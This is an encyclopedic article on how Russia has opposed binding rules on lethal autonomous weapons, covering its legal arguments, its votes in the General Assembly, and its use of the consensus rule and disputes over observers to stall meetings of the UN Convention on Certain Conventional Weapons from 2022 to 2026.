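# Russia's opposition to new rules on autonomous weapons and its use of consensus in the UN weapons convention

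## The weapons convention and its rule of consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its member states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but states have never agreed on a definition. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument on these weapons in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

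Russia opposes new rules on autonomous weapons. It holds that existing law is enough and that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only proper place to discuss the subject. The CCW decides by consensus, so one party's refusal can stop a decision that nearly all the others want.

### A framework treaty

The main text of the CCW covers general matters, such as who may join and how the parties can add to the treaty, and leaves the prohibitions to what are now five separate protocols. Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II, which the parties later amended, restricts mines and booby traps, and Protocol III limits incendiary weapons. Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of lasers that blind permanently. Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions and other remnants of war.

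A state accepts each protocol separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers governments a model declaration for accepting a protocol they had not accepted before. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that joined it, and Russia could decline to join.

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW) has 128 parties, according to the treaty register. They include Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Pakistan, Türkiye, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea. All eleven attended the annual meeting of November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The European Union, the ICRC, campaign groups and a few states outside the treaty attended as observers, who have no part in decisions. The parties meet every year and hold a Review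 Conference, the CCW's main decision-making meeting, roughly every five years.

### The talks up to the mandate of 2023

The discussion of autonomous weapons began in 2014 with informal meetings of experts. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference agreed to open a formal process the following year, according to *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* (2016) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Every party may take part in the resulting body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

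The GGE first produced eleven guiding principles, which it adopted in 2018 and 2019, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). One is that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons. Another is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and a third is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. The principles are not binding.

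At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to move from principles to treaty talks. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a majority called for a legally binding instrument, but a small number of major military powers objected, and the conference settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

The GGE's mandate sets out what it works on, for how long and toward what result. In November 2023 the parties agreed a more specific mandate, under which the GGE had to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus. The mandate deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding political declaration. The GGE was to meet for ten days a year, preferably finish before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference, but it needed until September 2026. Two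 months later the Review Conference replaced the mandate with one to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

### What consensus means

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) applies the same definition to disarmament and counts a request for a vote as an objection. In a meeting, the chair asks whether the parties wish to adopt the text and, if none speaks up within a few seconds, announces that it is so decided. The parties sometimes also decide in writing through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal stands unless somebody objects before a deadline.

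Consensus differs from unanimity because a state can dislike a text and still let it through. Ebo and Prizeman, both UNODA officials, give the example of a UN working group on the security of information technology, which adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The United States did not block the report, but it dissociated itself from four paragraphs. A decision can also be unanimous without being consensus in the strict sense. A 2018 conference on small arms adopted its outcome document by 98 votes to none, but delegations had earlier forced votes on two paragraphs about ammunition.

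Other disarmament bodies can decide by majority vote. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, put 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted at its eightieth session to a vote. United Nations rules allow meetings under the treaty that bans cluster munitions to decide substance by a two-thirds majority and procedure by a simple majority. Even a very large majority does not amount to consensus. In March 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Some delegations argued that support was so overwhelming that consensus existed anyway. The conference president ruled that it did not, and supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

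### Could the CCW vote?

The Fifth Review Conference adopted the current rules of procedure in 2016 as document CCW/CONF.V/4, according to its United Nations record, and the Sixth Review Conference used them again. They derive from the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006). Under Rule 34 of that draft, the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention", and none of the draft's rules sets a majority for any decision. Chairs and delegates in 2026 still cited rules by the draft's numbers (Rule 24 for the right of reply, Chapter X for observers), so the wording on decisions has very probably not changed since the draft.

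Article 8 does not specify whether a conference must adopt new protocols by consensus or by vote. Under the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1984), any party may propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen do, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. The conference must then adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which refers to how the convention was adopted in 1980. The rules for the yearly meetings on mines are even vaguer. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), those meetings decide according to "established practice under the Convention".

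Consensus in the CCW rests mostly on habit. The rules neither forbid a vote nor provide for one, so a party that called for a vote would have no agreed threshold to cite. The conference can amend the rules, but by the same habit it would decide by consensus. The GGE is the exception, because its 2023 mandate expressly required it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argued in a 2026 article that consensus in the CCW has moved "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible", and that such a system invites exploitation because anyone who withholds agreement gains disproportionate leverage. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, quotes the passage and adds that many other forums can settle a procedural dispute by majority vote, while the CCW cannot. This describes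 the practice accurately but slightly overstates the law, given how little the rules contain.

Stop Killer Robots has pressed states to use the majority route in Article 8. With 128 parties, the threshold is 65, and by the campaign's count 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. But a general declaration of readiness is weaker than written agreement sent to the Secretary-General, and it remains unsettled how a conference convened by a majority could adopt anything.

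### Where one objection can act

A CCW meeting follows a fixed order of business, and most steps need a separate decision. The provisional agenda of the Seventh Review Conference had 21 items, and the general debate did not come until item 11. An objection can be especially effective at five points.

1. The agenda. Until the parties adopt it, no item is formally open for discussion. A conference on Protocol V in November 2025 never got past this stage, and the United Nations (2025) record gives the lack of consensus as the reason.
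2. The rules of procedure. Each meeting confirms them afresh, although they hardly change, and they govern who may attend and speak. A party can also attach conditions to its consent. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, whose transcript is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), Russia agreed to the rules on the understanding that non-governmental observers would make no accusations against states. Otherwise, its delegate warned, the confirmation would be "null and void".
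3. The organisation of work. This covers the timetable, the committees and the order of speakers.
4. The final report. A party that let the debate run freely can still refuse the text at the end, or refuse it until the others take out particular words.
5. The next mandate. Without one, the GGE has no task and no authority to continue.

The last two steps give the objector a bargaining advantage that has little to do with skill. If the meeting ends without a decision, a state content with existing law loses nothing, while states that want new law lose the talks themselves. Those states therefore have reason to accept weaker wording late on the final night.

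When a meeting cannot adopt its agenda or confirm its rules, delegates may continue in what they call informal mode. The 2006 draft rules do not provide for this, but it lets delegates use the meeting time. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that the 2024 annual meeting became informal after Russia made its consent to the rules conditional on limits for observers. In informal mode, delegations can still give statements and negotiate drafts, and they can reach agreement. The 2023 meeting also ran informally and produced the GGE's mandate.

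The parties cannot take formal decisions in informal mode. To do so they have to return to formal session, where a single objection can again block a decision. Observers also lose their assured access. Under the rules, plenary meetings are normally open to the public, and observers may attend and submit papers, but nobody can rely on rules that the meeting has not confirmed. The 2023 talks on the mandate went on without civil society, and Reaching Critical Will complained that the CCW was operating "in the dark".

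### What speaks for the rule, and against it

The argument for consensus is that restrictions on a weapon do the most good when the states that build and use it accept them, and that those states are more willing to negotiate where they cannot be outvoted. Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with bringing militarily significant states into the CCW, including sceptics of new rules on autonomous weapons. Treaties negotiated outside the CCW lend the argument some support. States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but no state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations. Campaigners and like-minded governments moved negotiations on landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW and secured full bans, but Russia, the United States, China and India have joined neither treaty.

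Consensus has also produced law. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cites Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. The ICRC wants the CCW to act equally early on autonomous weapons by adopting a protocol on them.

Critics reply that the rule now mainly serves states that want to prevent any action. After the 2022 annual meeting, Acheson wrote in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (2022) that the CCW was becoming "a one-state forum". Mexico told the First Committee in 2024 that consensus could no longer be an imperative. This criticism is stronger for the CCW than it would be for many other bodies, because a party need not join a protocol it dislikes and so doesn't need a veto to avoid unwanted obligations. The consensus rule lets it stop other states from using the CCW to bind themselves.

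A defender of consensus can answer that a protocol puts political pressure on states outside it, and that rules without the main military powers would restrain the wrong armies. The strength of this defence depends on the kind of rule. Ebo and Prizeman think looser decision-making could plausibly work for norms of humanitarian law, whereas limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. Autonomous weapons fall between these cases because most of the proposed rules are about lawful use, but restraint by the states now developing the weapons would matter most.

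Other states also value the consensus rule. When members of the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, debated their own consensus rule in 2013, the United States, India, Pakistan, Iran and Algeria joined Russia in resisting attempts to reinterpret it, according to Reaching Critical Will. Ebo and Prizeman observe that states in that body can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. In the CCW, a lone Russian objection may likewise spare several other governments from having to object themselves.

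## Russia's case against new rules, and its votes in the General Assembly

Russia has made much the same case against new rules on autonomous weapons since 2017, in papers for the GGE and in statements to the General Assembly. It holds that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, that states have no agreed definition of them, that each state should decide how to keep them under human control, and that a treaty would be premature. Some of these arguments are stronger than Russia's critics acknowledge. The weakest is its 2017 claim that no working examples of these weapons existed.

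### Is existing law enough?

Russia's main legal claim, made in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), is that international humanitarian law applies in full to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". Nobody in the Group disputes that the law applies in full. Russia accepts that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It places responsibility for using the weapon on the official who sets its task and orders its use, while states, developers and manufacturers answer for their own decisions.

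Russia relies on national reviews to assess weapons before they reach the battlefield. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia points out that Article 36 does not prescribe how to conduct a review or oblige a state to share the result. Russia opposes a common mandatory procedure but would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets.

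This is an accurate reading of Article 36, but it makes the article difficult to rely on, because other governments cannot check what standard a review applied or whether it took place. Two states could act in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, because the law does not specify how much a commander must know about what the weapon will strike. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Russia responds that more states should join the protocol and withdraw their reservations to it.

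Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can aim more accurately than people and are not affected by an operator's errors or mental state, so they should hit fewer civilians by mistake. In 2021 it listed the operator's "ethical, religious or moral values" among human weaknesses, though many supporters of a treaty would consider those values a reason to keep a human operator.

The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, compares these claims with the war in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120% rise in such casualties from the year before. Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted and semi-autonomous weapons have weakened compliance with the law. The figures count against the promise of greater precision, but they are weaker evidence about autonomy. One of Mako's main examples is a drone steered through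 a fibre-optic cable, which Russian operators used to hunt civilians deliberately while keeping full control in real time. A treaty requiring human control would not have banned that drone, and existing law already forbids the attacks. The evidence counts more strongly against Russia's assurance that "faithful implementation" of existing law can deal with the concerns.

### The weapons that did not yet exist

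In November 2017, as the GGE held its first meeting, Russia stated that "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems remains the main problem", according to Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*. Russia argued that states could not sensibly ban weapons they understood only roughly. It added that civilian and military autonomy use the same technology, so restrictions on one might hold back the other.

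Russian companies were already marketing such weapons, and the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov advertised autonomous targeting and firing. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One that Russia was refusing to discuss the weapons on the grounds that they did not exist, even though its companies seemed to be racing to build them. Sales claims do not prove that a weapon works, and Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, thought Russians were also unsure how AI-driven systems would function in battle. But Bendett had documented a defence ministry robotics plan for 2014 to 2025 and at least ten research centres working on military autonomy. Russia was plainly trying to develop autonomous weapons, though it may have been right that nobody had a finished product.

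Russia then relied more on how the weapons are defined. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018) excludes existing highly automated weapons from the category and opposes any discussion of drones. It also objects to defining the weapons only by their ability to identify and strike targets, since that would cover systems already in service. Russia's 2024 submission defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator.

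That definition covers very few weapons. The exception for ordnance appears to exclude loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. Almost any role for the operator would exclude other weapons too. In 2018 Russia quoted its defence ministry's own working definition of an autonomous weapons system, which was much wider and included even remotely controlled machines.

Russia has also praised the performance of the weapons it described as hypothetical. Its delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee in 2023 that presentations "using concrete examples" had shown the weapons' value in defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). If these examples were highly automated systems, as Russia could argue, their record is poor evidence for the fully autonomous weapons it wants to leave unregulated.

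By 2026 countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human action, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several African civil wars. The 2017 premise is therefore out of date under the usual definition of autonomous weapons. It might still hold under Russia's narrower definition, because Mako finds that a human commander still makes the final decision to strike in Russia's AI-assisted systems.

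AFP also reported that 128 countries had agreed in September 2026 on a text defining the weapons. The text came from the GGE and is not binding, so international law still has no definition. But Russia can no longer say that states lack a common description to work from.

### Who decides what human control means

Russia agrees that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, "no matter how 'advanced' these systems may be", but insists that each state choose the forms and methods of control, which need not include direct operation. Many supporters of a treaty want to require "meaningful human control". Russia rejects the phrase, arguing that it has nothing to do with law and is likely to politicise the talks. In 2018 it also doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how significant control has to be.

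Russia is right that the phrase is vague, but the law of armed conflict already relies on vague terms. It bans attacks that cause "excessive" civilian harm, for example. States could also negotiate more precise wording.

The two sides are closer on substance than the quarrel over the phrase suggests. Russia's 2024 submission lists these among the ways to exercise control:

- limits on the types of target
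- limits on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates
- tests in a real operating environment
- trained and qualified operators
- the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, described growing agreement on very similar points in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022): that users should understand how a system functions and restrict where and for how long it operates. Russia itself wrote in 2021 that such limits could make the weapons more predictable and promote compliance with the law.

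They disagree about whether these measures can be made mandatory. Russia offers a list of options from which a government could choose reliability testing alone and declare the weapon under control. Russia's wording also calls for a weapon's design to allow intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which, read literally, could let another machine supervise the weapon.

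### Public conscience and the charge of haste

Russia maintains that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. The first two phrases come from the Martens Clause, which applies to cases that treaties do not cover. The clause is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, and the preamble of the CCW repeats it.

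Taken literally, the Russian claim is modest, and many supporters of a treaty could accept it. Few governments rest their case on conscience alone, though the heads of the UN and the Red Cross did speak of a "moral red line" in August 2026, in a joint call covered by The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia's objection does not address the other arguments for new rules. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that Egypt's representative, after voting for the 2023 resolution, said an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill and tied the point to human accountability. The resolution also warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

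Russia also argues more generally that restrictions of any kind would come too early. In 2021 it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, and called it "premature" even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct. In 2024 it repeated the point in nearly the same words and added that it saw no convincing reason for immediate restrictions. The United States made a similar argument in 2023, when it told the First Committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

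Other states increasingly disagreed. In September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including some outside the CCW. The number of states ready to negotiate doesn't show whether the technology is ready for rules, but Russia has never given a date or a clear test for when talks would be timely. The closest its papers come to a test is a shared understanding of what the weapons are, which under consensus requires Russia's own agreement.

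### The CCW as the only forum

Apart from its legal argument, Russia objects to moving the subject out of the CCW. It says the CCW strikes a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests, and that the GGE includes all the key states working on the technology. It argues that a move would be "counterproductive" because a second set of talks would undermine efforts to bring the CCW parties closer together.

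Russia has become firmer in describing the CCW as the right forum for discussing autonomous weapons. It called the CCW "an appropriate format" in 2018 and "an optimal forum" in 2021. In 2023 its delegate called the GGE "the only and best forum". In November 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the CCW "the only optimal one". Russia cites the GGE's guiding principles in support, but they call the CCW an appropriate framework, which does not rule out others.

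The point about membership has some merit, but the same military powers also belong to the General Assembly, along with more than sixty states that have not joined the CCW. Russia replies that the GGE is open to outsiders and that "all interested parties are welcome". But a week after saying this, it delayed the CCW's annual meeting by demanding limits on observers.

Human Rights Watch (2024) objects that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. If states may not take the subject to another forum, one country can decide the result for everyone by blocking a proposal in Geneva. Russia sees the rule as a strength, and in its working paper for the 2024 annual meeting it credited "consensus decisions" with producing the balance Russia values (Russian Federation, 2024).

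Governments that wanted new rules have also defended the CCW as the sole forum. In July 2022 Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and four other states circulated a joint paper urging the GGE's chair to adopt language saying so. The United States did not support it, and the proposal took up half a day of a five-day meeting. Article 36 complained that the diplomats were "handcuffing themselves to less progressive partners", although Germany, the Netherlands and Norway all had national commitments to act on autonomous weapons. All three co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject the following year.

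### The votes in New York

Austria introduced that resolution, 78/241, in 2023. It asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views of autonomous weapons and of the human role in the use of force, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the next year. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) expressed regret that the resolution did not call for negotiations.

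Russia still voted against it, and told the First Committee that the draft was meant to undermine the GGE. It also voted separately against four paragraphs. Two were in the preamble, one referring to human rights and the other to meetings outside the CCW, including one that Iran said had deliberately excluded some states. Of the other two, one contained a request for the views of organisations, scientists and industry, and the other set the agenda for the following year. The United States also opposed a parallel process, but voted in favour because it thought the report could help the GGE. Russia later contributed its 2024 submission to the report.

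Resolution 79/62 went further in 2024 by arranging informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member and observer, the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and industry. Human Rights Watch reported that the resolution contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one.

This time Russia voted separately against ten paragraphs, four in the preamble and six in the operative part. One of them set up the consultations, in which Russia saw no "added value". Russia also complained that the draft alternated between "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", emphasized dangers and left out benefits, and gave too much weight to ethics and human rights. The consultations took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended.

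The 2025 resolution, number 80/57, moved closer to Russia's position on where talks should take place. It called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and merely encouraged further exchanges elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), regretted that the resolution did not mandate more consultations. Russia still voted no. Concern for the CCW can hardly explain that vote by itself, and Russia was probably objecting in large part to the reference to negotiations.

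| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) | Voting against with Russia in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

The 2025 plenary figures, the latest available, are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The October 2026 committee count is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

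Few countries joined Russia in voting against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. India voted against the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024, and China abstained in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the United States switched to voting against, which gave Russia a far more powerful partner. On the same day, the two countries also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5.

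An abstention does not necessarily mean sympathy for Russia. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024, probably to keep their options open for defending themselves against Russia. Of those six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

### Explanations of Russia's position

Scholars disagree about the motives behind Russia's stated reasons. Many point to military interest, since Russia trails the United States and China in AI, wants to catch up without restrictions, and has an arms industry with weapons to sell. But a country that is behind might instead be expected to want limits on the leaders.

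Another interpretation is that Russia sees itself as a great power and so resists rules that it suspects other governments of writing for their own benefit, which would explain its repeated complaint that they divide weapons into "good" and "bad" according to political preference. Bendett made the related point in 2017 that Russia stresses the freedom of sovereign nations to choose their own military course. These interpretations are compatible with each other, but they are based on public statements and do not show how officials in Moscow reached their decisions.

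Russia's stance on other weapons suggests that much of its case has little to do with autonomy. Its November 2024 working paper also rejected calls to revise the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons, to resume expert work on anti-vehicle mines and to discuss explosive weapons in populated areas. It gave the same reason for the mines and the explosive weapons, that existing law was enough. In December 2025 Russia cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. A better definition of autonomous weapons would therefore probably not change Russia's vote.

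## Procedural objections that stopped or delayed meetings

Since 2022 Russia has repeatedly stopped or delayed CCW meetings before any substantive discussion, by objecting to the agenda, the rules of procedure or the order of speakers. Russia can do this without making any argument about autonomous weapons. It only has to persist, because meetings end on a fixed date and time spent on procedure leaves less for substance.

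In March 2022 Russia complained about sanctions. Its later objections were about observers, especially the European Union (EU), which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

### Two lost days in March 2022

The GGE had ten days of meetings in 2022. The first five, from 7 to 11 March, began less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), Russia resisted the opening of the session, alleging that discriminatory barriers kept it from participating fully, and then repeatedly blocked basic procedural decisions.

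Acheson (2022) reported in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* that Russia argued the sanctions imposed after the invasion made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow to Geneva. Switzerland answered that it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian government officials out. Germany said the journey had become less convenient but not impossible, and that Russia had deliberately sent nobody from Moscow. The United Kingdom recalled that COVID travel restrictions had kept it and a few other states away from the Sixth Review Conference three months earlier, and that these states had not held up the conference.

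The complaint had some factual basis, since even Germany conceded that the journey had become harder. But that did not amount to discrimination by the GGE. Russia had diplomats in the room who could speak, and they stopped the meeting for two days. The British comparison weakens Russia's case most, because the United Kingdom had missed a more important meeting.

After two days, the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, moved the session into an informal format so that delegates could at least talk. Stop Killer Robots asked him to keep the live stream running and he agreed, but Russia refused. That refusal is hard to reconcile with concern for experts stuck in Moscow, who could have followed the discussion on the webcast. It also shut out campaigners who were not in Geneva, and Acheson had to rely on second-hand accounts of the last three days.

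Those three days did produce a discussion of substance. Delegations took up three proposals:

- non-binding principles and good practices, from the United States and five allies
- a manual on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, from the United Kingdom
- a roadmap towards a new protocol, from ten states including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

Most delegations only asked clarifying questions and gave first reactions, because the proposals had arrived just before or during the session. On the last afternoon Switzerland warned, on behalf of 23 states, that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if it produced a substantive outcome. Russia's objection delayed and hid the debate but did not prevent it, and it used up two of the GGE's ten days for the year.

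The GGE returned to formal work at the next opportunity, its second session, although Stop Killer Robots had seen little chance of this happening soon. The Group adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules on the first day, 25 July, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The sanctions were still in force, so they had not made a formal meeting impossible in March. Russia's objection looks more like a protest against its isolation than a practical condition for taking part.

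In July the delegations also argued about how to record what had happened. Russia wanted the GGE's report to state that nobody had objected to meeting informally in March, and that substantive discussions had taken place only on 25 and 26 July (Acheson, 2022, *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*). The United States suggested explaining that the March talks were informal because Russia had blocked the agenda, and Russia objected to that too. The adopted report mentions an "informal format" from 9 to 11 March without giving a reason, and dates the formal discussion of proposals to 25 and 26 July. It omits Russia's statement that nobody had objected, but it also omits who had stopped the meeting and what delegates discussed once it resumed.

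### The dispute over observers

At the same July session Russia, backed by India, made what Acheson called a "very serious attempt" to undermine civil society's participation. Non-governmental organisations still took part. The United Nations report lists more than a dozen of them, and Stop Killer Robots addressed the GGE on the penultimate day. Of all the disputes over observers, this one had the clearest link to autonomous weapons, because Russia and India were also trying to block anything beyond a renewal of the GGE's existing mandate.

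The next large dispute came at the November 2023 annual meeting. The parties adopted their agenda on the first day, but Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless observers spoke only in informal mode. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, name 22 states that defended the existing practice, among them the United States, Japan, Mexico and Peru. The chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, offered several compromises over a full day, but Russia accepted none.

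The whole three-day meeting then went ahead informally, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called "unprecedented". This gave Russia roughly what it had demanded, since observers could speak only in informal mode, but the same limit applied to everyone else. The Red Cross addressed one of these sessions on 16 November (ICRC 2023). On the last day, observers had to leave while delegations discussed the draft report. Some of the closed talks ran so late that the lights reportedly went out under the UN's energy-saving measures.

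Russia set out more detailed terms for observers in November 2024. They could attend formal meetings and submit papers. Each could speak only once, informally and in a "nonpoliticized manner", in a special segment after the states had finished every substantive item. Varella lists eleven states that rejected the proposal. Austria pointed out that delegations could already raise points of order against political statements, and said Russia was spreading a "very wide safety net" to catch one specific problem. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily that it came close to amending them. Niger, which is affected by weapons the CCW covers, said it had hoped to discuss substance.

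Russia's legal argument is that Chapter 10 of the rules, on observers, is vague and does not give them an automatic right to speak. This is a reasonable reading of the wording. Austria itself cited no explicit right to speak, and appealed instead to the chapter's "clear intention" that observers take an active part. The case for letting them speak rests largely on practice, which for the EU goes back to the first Review Conference in 1995. But a gap in the rules would not by itself entitle one party to set its own terms for observers.

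After several hours of closed consultations, with most of the first day gone, the 2024 meeting continued informally and without a webcast. The parties then spent much of the last day discussing how to describe this in the final report. Russia again wanted to present the informal mode as a common choice, by recording that the parties had "decided" on it. Most speakers called it a practical arrangement that the chair had proposed because there was no consensus. The parties agreed to record that they had been unable to confirm the rules and that the chair's proposal "was not objected to and thus accepted".

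Russia faced criticism despite the restrictions, but it avoided having that criticism broadcast. During the informal debate in 2024, the EU condemned the invasion of Ukraine, and 46 states jointly expressed concern that Russia was violating the CCW there.

### Conferences without an agenda

The states that have joined the CCW's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war hold their own conferences each November. In 2024 France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States regretted that neither conference had been able to discuss substantive issues. A year later Russia submitted a paper on the rules of procedure to the conference on explosive remnants. The paper, a statement by its head of delegation titled *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025), repeated the terms of 2024 almost word for word and added that the confirmation of the rules would lapse if anyone disregarded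 them. Russia also presented the arrangement as a way to save time for the agenda.

The conference never agreed on an agenda. According to the United Nations' *Final document* (2025), it did not consider its own experts' report on clearing munitions and helping victims, so the report has "no official status". The conference on mines met the next day, and the United Nations' *Final document* (2025) of that meeting also records no consensus on the agenda or the rules. Neither document names the state responsible, but Russia had made its consent conditional in its paper, so its demand very probably prevented agreement, at least at the first conference.

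The dispute over observers prevented debate at both conferences, but the parties could still make decisions that nobody objected to. They approved cost estimates, topics for the next expert meetings and provisional agendas for 2026, and the conference on mines appealed for more states to join the protocol.

The CCW's annual meeting on 12 November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. The parties had scheduled three days, then cut the meeting to one and skipped the general debate. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, said he had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would take this form. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) does not attribute the format to Russia. The two previous annual meetings may have made a short one more attractive, but that is conjecture.

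Varella links the earlier procedural fights to the difficulty of finding a president for the 2026 Review Conference, but does not name Russia. The Eastern European Group gave up its turn, and the Non-Aligned Movement could not present a candidate. The Western group finally nominated the Swiss ambassador, Julian Thöni, in June 2026, five months before the conference.

Thöni got past the dispute in September, when he chaired the preparatory meeting. The meeting was formal and the UN broadcast it live, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). When Russia set the condition that observers accuse no state, Thöni said he took note of the remarks and would use his powers under the rules. He then asked whether the committee wished to confirm the observers, and nobody objected. This method lets Russia state a condition that the others never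 accept, but it works only when Russia is content to leave the difference unresolved. Russia said it had been flexible because the meeting was technical, and insisted that this set no precedent.

### The blocked agendas of November 2026

Russia was less flexible two months later, when the conferences on explosive remnants and on mines, held on 12 and 13 November, both ended without adopting an agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia complained the EU was still misusing its observer status to "politicise the discussion". Russia demanded that observers speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, in a non-politicised manner, and that the entire segment stop if any party reported a breach.

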